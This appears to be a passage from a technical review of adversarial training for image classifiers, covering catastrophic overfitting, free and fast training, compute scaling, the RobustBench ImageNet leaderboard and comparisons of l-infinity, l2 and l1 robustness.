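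*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked the collapse on CIFAR-10. In plain FGSM training, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same batches, the direction of the training attack lost all similarity to that of a PGD attack, so the network was effectively training on harmless changes.

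The collapsed network has learned to withstand changes of particular sizes. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested such a network with one-step attacks of different strengths and found high accuracy at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. A multi-step attack can stop at these intermediate sizes, which one-step training with a zero start never includes. Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern in PGD attacks on collapsed networks, where fewer pixel changes reached the limit than in attacks on robust networks.

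To detect the collapse, a trainer has to run a multi-step attack periodically. Wong and colleagues recommend a 5-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, which adds almost no computation. The attack must be strong enough to reveal the collapse. When Pan used three steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255, measured accuracy rose to 86% during the collapse. Starting from the clean image, those three steps can change a pixel by at most 6/255, so the attack cannot reach the edge of the allowed range.

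Teymourian and colleagues propose an earlier warning that needs no additional attack. It compares the pixel gradients at the random start and at the finished attacked image, which are both available during one-step training. The gradients agree if the loss surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped between the two points. In a CIFAR-10 run, the agreement between the gradients began to fall about 50 batches before the one-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated. Their training method, SORA, uses the gradients to adapt the maximum step size and draws step sizes at random below it.

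Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but it ends training before the network has finished learning. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations initialized at zero, it recovered 38.9% accuracy under PGD, at a clean accuracy of only 71.1%. Pan instead keeps a running average of the weights and resets the network to it when accuracy under PGD drops. The average changes slowly and stayed robust throughout the collapse. Over a full run of plain FGSM training, the reset alone fails because the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combines it with two loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and attacked images close. Adding the reset to these terms reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none.

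Wong and colleagues tested the random start on ImageNet, and their networks remained robust at both radii. They demonstrated early stopping only on CIFAR-10, and the largest dataset in Pan's experiments was Tiny ImageNet. The newer remedies may therefore matter less for ImageNet than their CIFAR-10 results suggest. Teymourian and colleagues associate the failure with fixed, relatively large attacks, and the usual CIFAR-10 radius is two to four times the radii in the ImageNet runs. But Wong and colleagues' two successful settings used one architecture, so they do not show that a random start is always enough at 4/255, especially for longer training or for transformers.

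### Accuracy at the standard radius

The main results of both papers, 43% robust accuracy on ImageNet, are for a radius of 2/255. Attacks at that radius reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero, as the first row of the free training results shows. But the standard radius later became 4/255, where a ResNet-50 with free or fast training had 30% to 32% accuracy under PGD.

Shafahi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with a conventional two-step PGD attack at 4/255. It scored 64.1% on clean images and 36.3% under 100-step PGD, compared with 60.2% and 31.8% for free training, but took 3.5 times as long to train. A ResNet-152 with free training came close to the conventional ResNet-50, scoring 64.4% and 36.0%. They estimated that training it took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the ResNet-50, or roughly 120 hours, compared with 174 hours for the conventional ResNet-50.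 At similar accuracy, free training therefore saved about 30% of the training time, rather than the roughly 70% it saved when both methods used a ResNet-50. The larger network also takes more computation to run after training.

The CIFAR-10 results of Wong and colleagues support the same conclusion. With the same speed-ups as fast training, 7-step PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while one-step fast training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. Their claim that one-step training matches PGD training is true for the older published PGD figure of 45.8%, but not for this stronger baseline.

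For groups with one machine, losing a few points of accuracy was still worthwhile. A ResNet-152 trained with the free method came within about 4 points of the 39.7% that Qin and colleagues had measured for the same design trained with 30 attack steps at 4/255, although the tests differed. Without the faster methods, many groups could not have trained a robust ImageNet model.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that both methods also assume an l-infinity limit. One sign step makes a fairly strong l-infinity attack, whereas one l1 step changes only a few pixel values. The way to train a robust ImageNet model with the least compute therefore relied on the l-infinity norm, which may have helped that norm become the default.

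### Returns to additional compute

Free and fast training reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of robustness. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied how much robustness improves with more compute. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand GPU-hours. The networks had 36 million to 266 million parameters, and training used 1 to 10 attack steps over 100 or 400 epochs, in some cases with a million synthetic images.

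They sorted the runs into 19 ranges of training compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each range, and fitted a power law:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \cdot (\text{FLOPs})^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.01$$

With this exponent, ten times as much compute raises accuracy by a factor of only 1.023, for example from 55.0% to 56.3%. The electricity bill grows almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that adding compute alone is an inefficient way to improve robustness. Synthetic data, the choice of loss and the size of the network were the best predictors of a run's accuracy, ahead of the number of attack steps.

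The exponent is uncertain. Debenedetti and colleagues ran each configuration once and could not reproduce the best published recipe they tried. Their version reached 59.9%, compared with 63.6% in the original paper. This gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, so small recipe details could hide the effect of scale or be mistaken for it. They also found better returns when training included synthetic images, which suggests that a lack of data limited many of the other runs.

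The study does not cover ImageNet, which Debenedetti and colleagues considered impractical. One of their long runs with a large network already took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs. For the ImageNet ResNets that Shafahi and colleagues trained with the free method, accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 31.8% for ResNet-50, 34.3% for ResNet-101 and 36.0% for ResNet-152, with training times in the ratio 1 : 1.7 : 2.4. The same formula fits these figures with an exponent of about 0.14, far above the CIFAR-10 value. Three networks over such a narrow range cannot establish a trend, but they are a reason not to apply the CIFAR-10 exponent directly to ImageNet.

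### Free training in 2025

Free training was still a practical way to produce many robust ImageNet models in late 2025. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used it to train 36 architectures, from small MobileNets to a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, on TPUs from a Google research programme. They trained every model with four replays per batch and a radius of 2/255.

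Awad and colleagues needed so many models to study transferred attacks. They computed attacks at 16/255 on four small architectures and applied them to eight larger ones. Robust target networks classified 48.1% of the images correctly when the attack came from an ordinarily trained network, but only 13.2% when it came from another adversarially trained one. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on similar features, such as an animal's head and legs, so a change that disrupts these features in one network also disrupts them in others. Releasing a robust model may therefore help attackers fool other robust models. However, the attack radius was eight times the training radius, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer at the sizes these models were trained to resist.

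Under 20-step PGD at 2/255, the 36 models' accuracy ranged from 20.2% to 40.8%. Size helped some families more than others. Accuracy rose from 34.8% for the smallest EfficientNet, a convolutional network, to 40.8% for the largest. Among vision transformers with 16-pixel patches, it rose from 26.0% for the smallest to 36.0% for the second smallest and then stayed below 37%, even though the largest had almost 14 times as many parameters as the second smallest.

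The ResNet-50 in the collection scored 31.5%, below the 43.4% that Shafahi and colleagues had reported for the same architecture, radius and number of replays. Awad and colleagues used a smaller attack step, 0.6/255 instead of 2/255, and used the loss on clean images to decide when to stop training their convolutional networks. Either choice could have reduced robustness. At 4/255, twice the radius used in training, the ResNet-50 scored 13.2% and the best of the 36 models scored 19.0%.

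## RobustBench and the l-infinity standard for ImageNet

The ImageNet results of 2018 to 2020 came from attacks of different strengths, at radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and on different test images, so the published figures did not show which network was the most robust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) describe RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model in the same way. They counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and argued that it was often unclear which defences worked and which only made the usual attacks fail.

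RobustBench began in 2020 with CIFAR-10, where it ranks models separately for l-infinity changes at radius 8/255 and l2 changes at radius 0.5. For ImageNet, it ranks models against adversarial attacks only for l-infinity changes, at radius 4/255. A second ImageNet ranking covers common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker.

### Test procedure and admission rules

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on 5,000 images, drawn once at random from the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set, because testing on all of them would take too much computation. The organisers repeat the test themselves instead of relying on the submitted figures. With 5,000 images, the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points for a model with robust accuracy near 60%. The choice of images can matter more in smaller tests. A Swin-L, a larger version of the Swin-B transformer, has 59.6% robust accuracy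 on the RobustBench images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for the same model on a different sample of 1,000.

Each model may resize and crop the images in its own way, and may use inputs larger than the usual 224 by 224 pixels. The radius stays at 4/255 because the l-infinity norm limits each pixel value separately. With more pixels, the attacker has more values to change, but Singh and colleagues found that testing at a higher resolution still increased robust accuracy. Choosing a higher resolution can therefore improve a model's ranking.

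A model must satisfy three rules:

- Its output must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the pixel values. A network that first rounds its input to a few levels breaks this rule, because the rounding leaves gradient-based attacks with nothing to follow.
- It must be deterministic. A network that adds random noise can give different answers for the same image, which makes gradients noisy and robust accuracy itself harder to define.
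- It must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very slow.

Defences that break these rules have often turned out to block standard attacks without making the network much more robust. Testing them properly requires an adaptive attack, designed for that particular defence. Croce and colleagues chose to test fewer defences reliably, and they accept that this biases the leaderboard. The ban on randomness also excludes randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can guarantee robustness to l2 changes. As a result, some of the main ImageNet work on l2 is missing from the leaderboard.

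Submitters must also have a public paper and share the trained weights with the organisers, though they need not make the weights public. If they don't share the weights, the organisers mark the entry as unverified and may later remove it.

Even under these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. The gradient-free Square Attack did much better on this network than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, a sign that the gradients were misleading. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. Outside researchers can also submit results from stronger attacks, and the leaderboard reports the lowest accuracy anyone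 has found.

### The ImageNet ranking in 2026

The top models in the ImageNet ranking are large vision transformers and ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks with a more modern design than ResNets. MIMIR, in first place, builds on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The second-placed Swin-L comes from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). MeanSparse modifies a network after training, and MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The figures below come from the model table that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software, as of May 2026. The last three rows show older and ordinary networks for comparison.

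| Place | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Comprehensive Study, Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | MixedNUTS, ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | Comprehensive Study, ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 7 | Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-L | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 27 | ResNet-50 from a 2019 software library | 62.56% | 29.22% |
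| 28 | Wong and colleagues, ResNet-50 with fast training | 55.62% | 26.24% |
| 30 | ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The difference between first and second place is 6 images out of 5,000, far too few to show that either model is more robust. The second-placed model dates from February 2023, so the best listed score has hardly changed since then. Before that, it had doubled in less than four years, from 29% for the 2019 ResNet-50. The network with fast training had 30.2% accuracy under PGD in its original paper, about 4 points higher than its accuracy under AutoAttack.

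The third-placed model, a MeanSparse Swin-L, shows why attacks beyond AutoAttack matter. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, lists it as the most robust ImageNet model, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. The RobustBench table gives it 58.92%, probably because another attack reduced its accuracy further, and this lower figure puts it slightly behind an unmodified Swin-L. MeanSparse models also score 2 to 3 points lower in the RobustBench tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than in Bunzel's survey.

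The model table does not include AdvXL, Wang and colleagues' method for very large datasets. The full leaderboard has a few more models than the table, but Bunzel found that 29 of the leaderboard's 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional training data, so at most one could be an AdvXL model. People generally add models by submitting them through the project's GitHub page, and Bunzel notes that the newest model dates from 2024. The top model on RobustBench therefore has the highest score among submitted models, which may be lower than the best published result.

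### How l-infinity became the default

Papers that give a reason for using l-infinity mostly cite its popularity. Croce and colleagues began with l-infinity and l2 because these were the most studied threat models, and took their radii from earlier papers. Singh and colleagues trained only against l-infinity attacks because it was "the most popular and well-studied setup". These statements explain why later researchers followed the convention but not how it arose. The technical reasons below are inferences from how the attacks and tests work.

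Adversarial training on ImageNet likely focuses on the l-infinity norm partly because early work did. FGSM, one of the earliest attacks, takes a sign step, and researchers kept using sign steps on ImageNet, from the first runs in 2016 to free and fast training. Projects that kept the same norm could reuse earlier code and compare their results with earlier ones.

The l-infinity norm is also convenient to compute with. The perturbation bound and the valid pixel range both limit each value separately, so clipping each value gives the exact projection onto their intersection. For l2, an attacker can shrink the perturbation to the radius and then clip the pixels, which gives an allowed image but not always the nearest one. This takes little extra work, so projection alone does little to explain why l-infinity is more common than l2. Computational convenience is a stronger reason to prefer l-infinity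 to l1, because exact l1 projection is more complicated and l1 attacks need more steps.

An l-infinity radius is also easy to interpret, because it caps the change to every pixel value equally, whatever the image size. The l2 and l1 norms depend on resolution. If a network takes images of 384 by 384 pixels instead of 224 by 224, an equally visible change has an l2 norm 1.7 times as large and an l1 norm 2.9 times as large. An l2 or l1 ranking that allowed different resolutions would therefore need a rule for adjusting the radius.

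Reliable testing also came later for l1, since the l1 version of AutoAttack only appeared in 2021, when RobustBench already had its first ImageNet entries. This may explain why there was no l1 ranking at the start, but not why there was no l2 ranking.

A ranking gives researchers a further reason to use the same norm. On RobustBench, they can compare an ImageNet model trained at an l-infinity radius of 4/255 with about 30 others under the same test, but there is no ImageNet ranking for l2 models. The CIFAR-10 rankings help to separate this effect from l-infinity's earlier popularity, because they have covered both norms from the start.

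| CIFAR-10 entries | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | 46 | 9 |
| 2021 | 63 | 18 |
| July 2026 | 98 | 20 |

The 2020 counts come from an early version of the website, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, and include one ordinary network in each ranking. L-infinity was already about five times as common as l2 when the leaderboard began, so RobustBench did not create the preference. The l2 ranking has gained only about two models since 2021, compared with 35 for l-infinity, so an official ranking was not enough to attract many new l2 entries. An l2 ranking for ImageNet might also have attracted few entries.

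RobustBench also tests each model only in the threat model it was trained for, so an l-infinity network can fail completely against l1 attacks without losing its rank. Croce and colleagues present this restriction as an advantage, citing criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences against changes they were not designed to resist. The restriction is fair to the developers of a defence but less useful to someone who deploys the model, because a real attacker can choose any kind of change.

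In 2021, Croce and colleagues suggested possible new leaderboards for l1 perturbations, combinations of several norms, and perturbations not used in training. They planned to add threat models once these were "widely accepted in the community". This condition favours the existing standard, since researchers are less likely to adopt a threat model that has no leaderboard. As of 2026, the ImageNet leaderboards still include none of the suggested threat models.

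### Radii for l2 and l1

Without a common ranking, ImageNet researchers have not settled on a standard radius for l2 or l1. Published results use l2 radii of 64/255, 2 and 3, and l1 radii of 75 and 255. The table shows how different these radii are for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Norm and radius | Change per value if spread evenly | Values that can cross the full range |
|---|---|---|
| l2, 64/255 | 0.16/255 | 0 |
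| l2, 2 | 1.3/255 | 4 |
| l2, 3 | 2.0/255 | 9 |
| l1, 75 | 0.13/255 | 75 |
| l1, 255 | 0.43/255 | 255 |

The largest l2 radius, 3, is about twelve times the smallest, 64/255. At 64/255, an attacker who changes only one pixel value can move it by 64 levels, a quarter of its range. At 3, the attacker can move nine values across their full range. High robust accuracy at 64/255 therefore gives little information about robust accuracy at 3, and comparing the two as "l2 robustness" would be misleading.

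The l2 radius for CIFAR-10 has to be rescaled for ImageNet, because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. The l2 norm of an evenly spread change grows with the square root of the number of values, so the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet. RobustBench's l-infinity radius for ImageNet is half its CIFAR-10 radius, and halving 3.5 gives 1.75, close to the radius of 2 that Singh and colleagues use. This calculation makes 2 a reasonable choice, but it does not show that researchers chose it for this reason.

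Singh and colleagues test models at an l2 radius of 2 and an l1 radius of 75 on the same 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. This is the closest thing to a common test for all three norms, because anyone can repeat it with public software and compare one model's scores across the norms. Other groups would need to use the same two radii before anyone could rank their results.

### The loss of clean accuracy

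Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but often omit the accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. For the leaderboard's models, Bunzel collected these values from a public software library and from the papers that introduced each architecture.

In its tables, *VanillaBench* reports a mean clean accuracy of 73.1% and a mean robust accuracy of 46.7% for the 30 ImageNet models. Their clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same architecture with ordinary training. The median loss was 7.7 points and the largest was 20.5. Nearly all of their robust accuracy came from adversarial training, since an ordinary ResNet-50 has none at this radius. Some figure captions contradict the tables. One gives a reference accuracy of 93.6% for ordinary ImageNet models, but the best such model in the tables has 91.0%.

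Comparing models only within the ranking would hide this loss, because the most robust networks also have some of the highest clean accuracies. Larger and newer architectures improve both. The 2019 entry had a clean accuracy of 62.6%, while the 2024 entries averaged 77.4%. But the ten most robust models were still, on average, 4.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the median ordinary model trained without extra data.

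The 8.5-point average is approximate. The reference networks had their own training recipes and tests, so part of each difference may come from something other than adversarial training. For the older architectures in the software library, Bunzel chose the original training recipe over an improved one that would have given higher reference accuracies and larger accuracy losses. One robust ImageNet model scored 0.4 points higher than its reference, which may be due to a better recipe rather than to adversarial training.

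On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found a mean loss of 7.6 points for l-infinity models and 3.5 points for l2 models. He attributes the smaller loss to the weaker l2 limit. This method could not compare the two norms on ImageNet because the ImageNet leaderboard has only l-infinity models.

### Objections to the radius and the resolution

Lorenz and colleagues question the benchmark in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021, revised 2024). They object mainly to its best-known ranking, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They argue that AutoAttack's changes at this radius are unrealistically strong, since simple detectors and human observers can identify the attacked images almost perfectly. Other attacks fooled networks about as often and were much harder to detect. The paper also argues that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones, because gradient-based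 attacks seem to become easier to detect as resolution increases.

The disagreement is partly about what a radius should represent. Croce and colleagues rely on radii small enough that the correct label stays the same, which is a weaker requirement than that the change be invisible. If a person sees noise in a photograph but still recognises a terrier, a classifier should recognise it too. A network that withstands every change up to 8/255 also withstands every smaller one, so a high score at a large radius is still informative. But two networks could rank differently at a smaller radius, and a ranking at a single radius would not show this.

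Detection also changes the attacker's task. Under RobustBench's assumptions, the attacker knows everything about the model. If the system includes a detector, the attacker would know everything about that too and could try to fool both at once. High detection rates against AutoAttack are therefore weak evidence that a detector would stop a determined attacker, because AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors. They do show that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed.

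The ImageNet ranking partly answers the objection about small images, since it uses much larger ones and half the radius. Singh and colleagues give the objection some support, finding that several conclusions from a study of robust transformers on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet did not hold on the full ImageNet dataset. The objection about detection may apply more strongly to the ImageNet ranking if attacks are easier to detect at higher resolution.

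Lorenz and colleagues' case is strongest against using a leaderboard score to judge the security of a deployed system. Croce and colleagues agree that resistance to small norm-limited changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in practice. The objections matter less for comparing training methods, as long as the comparison uses one dataset and one radius.

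### A study of human categorization

The choice of threat model also affects research that uses robust networks to study other questions. Reznik and colleagues asked whether adversarially trained classifiers divide images into categories as people do. They used a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, all trained against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255.

For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images on which the two confidently disagreed. An evolutionary search adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier strongly predicted, say, a lion and the other a race car. This gave 1,008 images across eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two predicted classes, with ten judgments per image.

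Each network matched individual human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing, on images made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The majority choice of the other participants matched the same human choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. These images are a severe test because the search that produces them targets each network's particular weaknesses, but they do not guarantee a near-chance result. In a simulation where human choices followed one network's own probabilities, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them.

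Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other models from RobustBench that they had not used to generate the images. They started with the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models and removed those related to the networks used in the search. The 17 models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust models did not agree with people significantly more often.

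These results are consistent with the networks' measured robustness, because the generated images were not small alterations of natural photographs. They suggest that making a network robust in a small region around each training image has little effect on how it classifies images far outside those regions. But all 21 networks came from work on the same l-infinity threat model, so the study cannot separate the effects of this norm from those of adversarial training in general. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether the findings would hold for other definitions of robustness. Testing this would require ImageNet networks trained against l2 or l1 changes, which the RobustBench collection does not include.

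## ResNets trained against l2 changes

RobustBench has no ranking for ImageNet networks trained against l2 changes, but overlapping groups of researchers at MIT and Microsoft released two sets of them in 2019 and 2020. Most are ResNets, and later studies still use them. Comparing them with l-infinity networks of the same design shows how the choice of norm affects a network.

### The models and their training

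In 2019, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues released *Robustness (Python Library)*, a set of tools for training and attacking networks. It came with one ResNet-50 trained against l2 changes at radius 3 and two trained against l-infinity changes, at 4/255 and 8/255. In the library's own tests, the l2 model classified 50.7% of images correctly under an l2 attack at radius 1, 43.0% at radius 2 and 35.2% at radius 3. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.4% at radius 1.

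Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained a much larger collection for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). It has 42 networks trained against l2 changes and only 15 trained against l-infinity changes, the opposite of the usual balance. The l2 networks include four ResNets of different sizes, each trained at nine radii from 0.01 to 5, and six other architectures trained at radius 3. The weights are publicly available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023).

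Every network in the collection started from random weights and trained for 90 epochs with batches of 512 images. The learning rate began at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten every 30 epochs. Each attack took three steps, each two thirds of the radius of the allowed ball, so it could cross the ball from one side to the other.

Three attack steps need four passes per image under the K+1 rule, or 360 over the whole run. That is about four times as many as free training and about a ninth as many as the 2018 feature denoising run. Researchers who reused the recipe in 2025 needed one to four days per ImageNet network on Nvidia A100 GPUs. Salman and colleagues also used three steps for l-infinity, so l2 training needed no more compute, and compute therefore does not explain why l2 networks are rarer.

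Clean accuracy falls as the l2 radius grows, and it falls less in wider networks:

| Network | Ordinary training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 53.1% | 45.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 77.0% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 66.9% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 77.9% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 65.2% |

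At an l2 radius of 3, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 16.7 points for ResNet-18 and by 8.2 points for the widest network. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same effect of width on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity training. Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against l-infinity changes at the standard radius of 4/255, and it had a clean accuracy of 63.9%, so this radius and an l2 radius of 3 reduce clean accuracy by similar amounts.

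### Two ResNet-50s from one library

Croce and Hein tested the library's l2 model and its l-infinity model with a radius of 4/255 against changes in all three norms. They used the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack, which they had found to be accurate enough for adversarially trained networks. Because the two models share an architecture, a dataset and a code library, this is the closest available comparison of the two training norms.

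| Test | Trained against l2 (radius 3) | Trained against l-infinity (radius 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 58.7% | 62.9% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 25.0% | 29.8% |
| l2, radius 2 | 40.5% | 17.7% |
| l1, radius 255 | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| All three (union accuracy) | 13.5% | 0.0% |

The l2 model is 4 to 5 points less accurate than the l-infinity model on clean images and under l-infinity attack, but 23 points more accurate under l2 attack and 14 points more accurate under l1 attack. It still has most of the l-infinity model's accuracy under l-infinity attack, while the l-infinity model has less than half of the l2 model's accuracy under l2 attack.

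The size of the training changes does not explain this difference. The l-infinity model was trained on changes with l2 norms of up to about 6.1, twice the radius of the l2 training, but never on changes concentrated on a few values. The largest l2 ball that fits inside the l-infinity cube has a radius of 4/255 (0.016), less than 1% of the radius in the l2 test. The l2 ball of radius 3 contains an l-infinity cube of radius 2/255, half the radius in the l-infinity test. Training against l2 changes therefore covers a good part of the l-infinity threat model, while l-infinity training covers very little of the l2 one. The l1 test goes far beyond both threat models, since an l1 change of 255 can have an l2 norm of 16.

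The l2 model misclassifies 41.3% of test images without any attack and 59.5% under l2 attack at radius 2. The attack adds 18 points of error, compared with 45 for the l-infinity model, so the l2 model's accuracy under attack is low mainly because its clean accuracy is low. An l1 attack adds 45 points, so the model is not robust to l1 changes.

Croce and Hein's other results show that much of this depends on the architecture. A second ResNet-50, which another group had trained against l-infinity changes, scored 36.7% under l-infinity attack, 7 points more than the library's model, but only 15.6% under l2 attack and 0.0% under l1 attack. Better l-infinity training of the same network did not help in the other norms. XCiT-S, a small vision transformer with l-infinity training, scored 72.8% on clean images, 41.7% under l-infinity attack and 45.3% under l2 attack. It beat the l2-trained ResNet-50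 even under l2 attack, and did worse only under l1 attack, where it scored 2.7%. For l2 robustness, a newer architecture can matter more than training against l2 changes, but the l1 results do not show the same effect.

### Training on one kind of change and testing on others

Two models, each trained at a single radius, cannot show whether l2 training is better in general. Kang, Sun and colleagues had already run a broader comparison in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). They used only 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to save compute, but kept the images at full resolution. They trained ResNet-50s for 90 epochs against five types of attack, each at six or seven radii, with each radius double the last. They then tested every network against all 32 combinations of type and radius.

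Three of the types were l-infinity, l2 and l1 changes. The fourth limits the change in JPEG compression's frequency space instead of in the pixels. The fifth, an elastic attack, shifts the pixels along a smooth field, as if the picture were printed on rubber. For l1, Kang and colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to avoid the difficult projection. At each step, the algorithm finds the pixel values with the largest gradient entries, moves as many of them to the end of their range as the l1 budget allows, and averages the result with the earlier steps.

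Each attack targeted a random wrong class. Attacks ran for 10 steps in training and 50 in testing, or 30 and 100 for elastic changes. In training, the radius was drawn at random between zero and the maximum.

In the full grid of results, training against strong elastic changes raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other type. When Kang and colleagues paired each l2 radius with an l-infinity radius, the l2 network was slightly worse against l-infinity attacks and better against all the others. This held for five consecutive pairs, so it did not depend on a single choice of radius. In each pair, the l2 radius was about three quarters of the length of a change that shifts every value by the full l-infinity radius, so the l2 networks were not training on larger changes overall.

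Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of test radii can easily mislead. When they left out the small radii for l1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large ones for l-infinity and l2, the l1 attack appeared stronger than the l-infinity, l2 and JPEG attacks, and training on other attack types appeared to give almost no protection against elastic attacks. Both impressions disappeared when they tested the full range of radii. The table of two ResNet-50s could mislead in the same way because it has only one radius per norm.

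### Attacks beyond the three norms

In a follow-up, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, added three attacks that no norm on the pixels describes. One renders fog over the image, one adds snowflakes, and one overlays wavy patterns called Gabor noise. In each case the attacker adjusts the settings of the effect, such as the direction and brightness of the snow, to cause the most harm. The results use a relative score:

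$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A at radius ε_k. ATA is the best accuracy that any ResNet-50 trained against A reached at that radius. A score of 100 therefore means the network does as well as the best ResNet-50s trained against A. The last column of the table averages the scores for six attacks: l1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. The l2 radii are rescaled to pixel values between 0 and 1.

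| Trained against | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | l2 score | Mean of six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| l2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
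| l2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| l2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

As the l-infinity training radius grows from 4/255 to 16/255, the l-infinity score keeps rising while the scores for l2 and the six other attacks fall. Someone who tested only with l-infinity attacks would miss this decline. Training against l2 changes shows no such trade-off up to a radius of 9.4, so Kang and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for this test. They also tried training on both norms, using whichever attacked image had the higher loss. This doubled the compute and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

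The advantage of l2 is clearest at large radii. At the standard l-infinity radius of 4/255, it mostly disappears when networks are compared at equal clean accuracy. Interpolating between the l2 rows to the l-infinity network's clean accuracy of 83.9% gives a mean score of about 42, no better than that network's score. At a clean accuracy of 79.8%, the same calculation gives about 49 for l2 and 42 for l-infinity.

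Training against l2 changes has not been clearly shown to be better in general, and Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10 are another reason for caution. They applied the fog, snow, Gabor, elastic and JPEG attacks to two networks of the same design. The l-infinity-trained network averaged 37.8% accuracy and the l2-trained network 36.2%. The l2 network did better against fog and JPEG changes, and the l-infinity network against snow and Gabor noise. These tests do not refute the ImageNet result, because CIFAR-10 images are small and the tests used only one training radius per norm.

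AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, gives some protection against these attacks without adversarial training. It raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy, but 23.2 is still less than half the score of the best l2 network.

### Transfer learning

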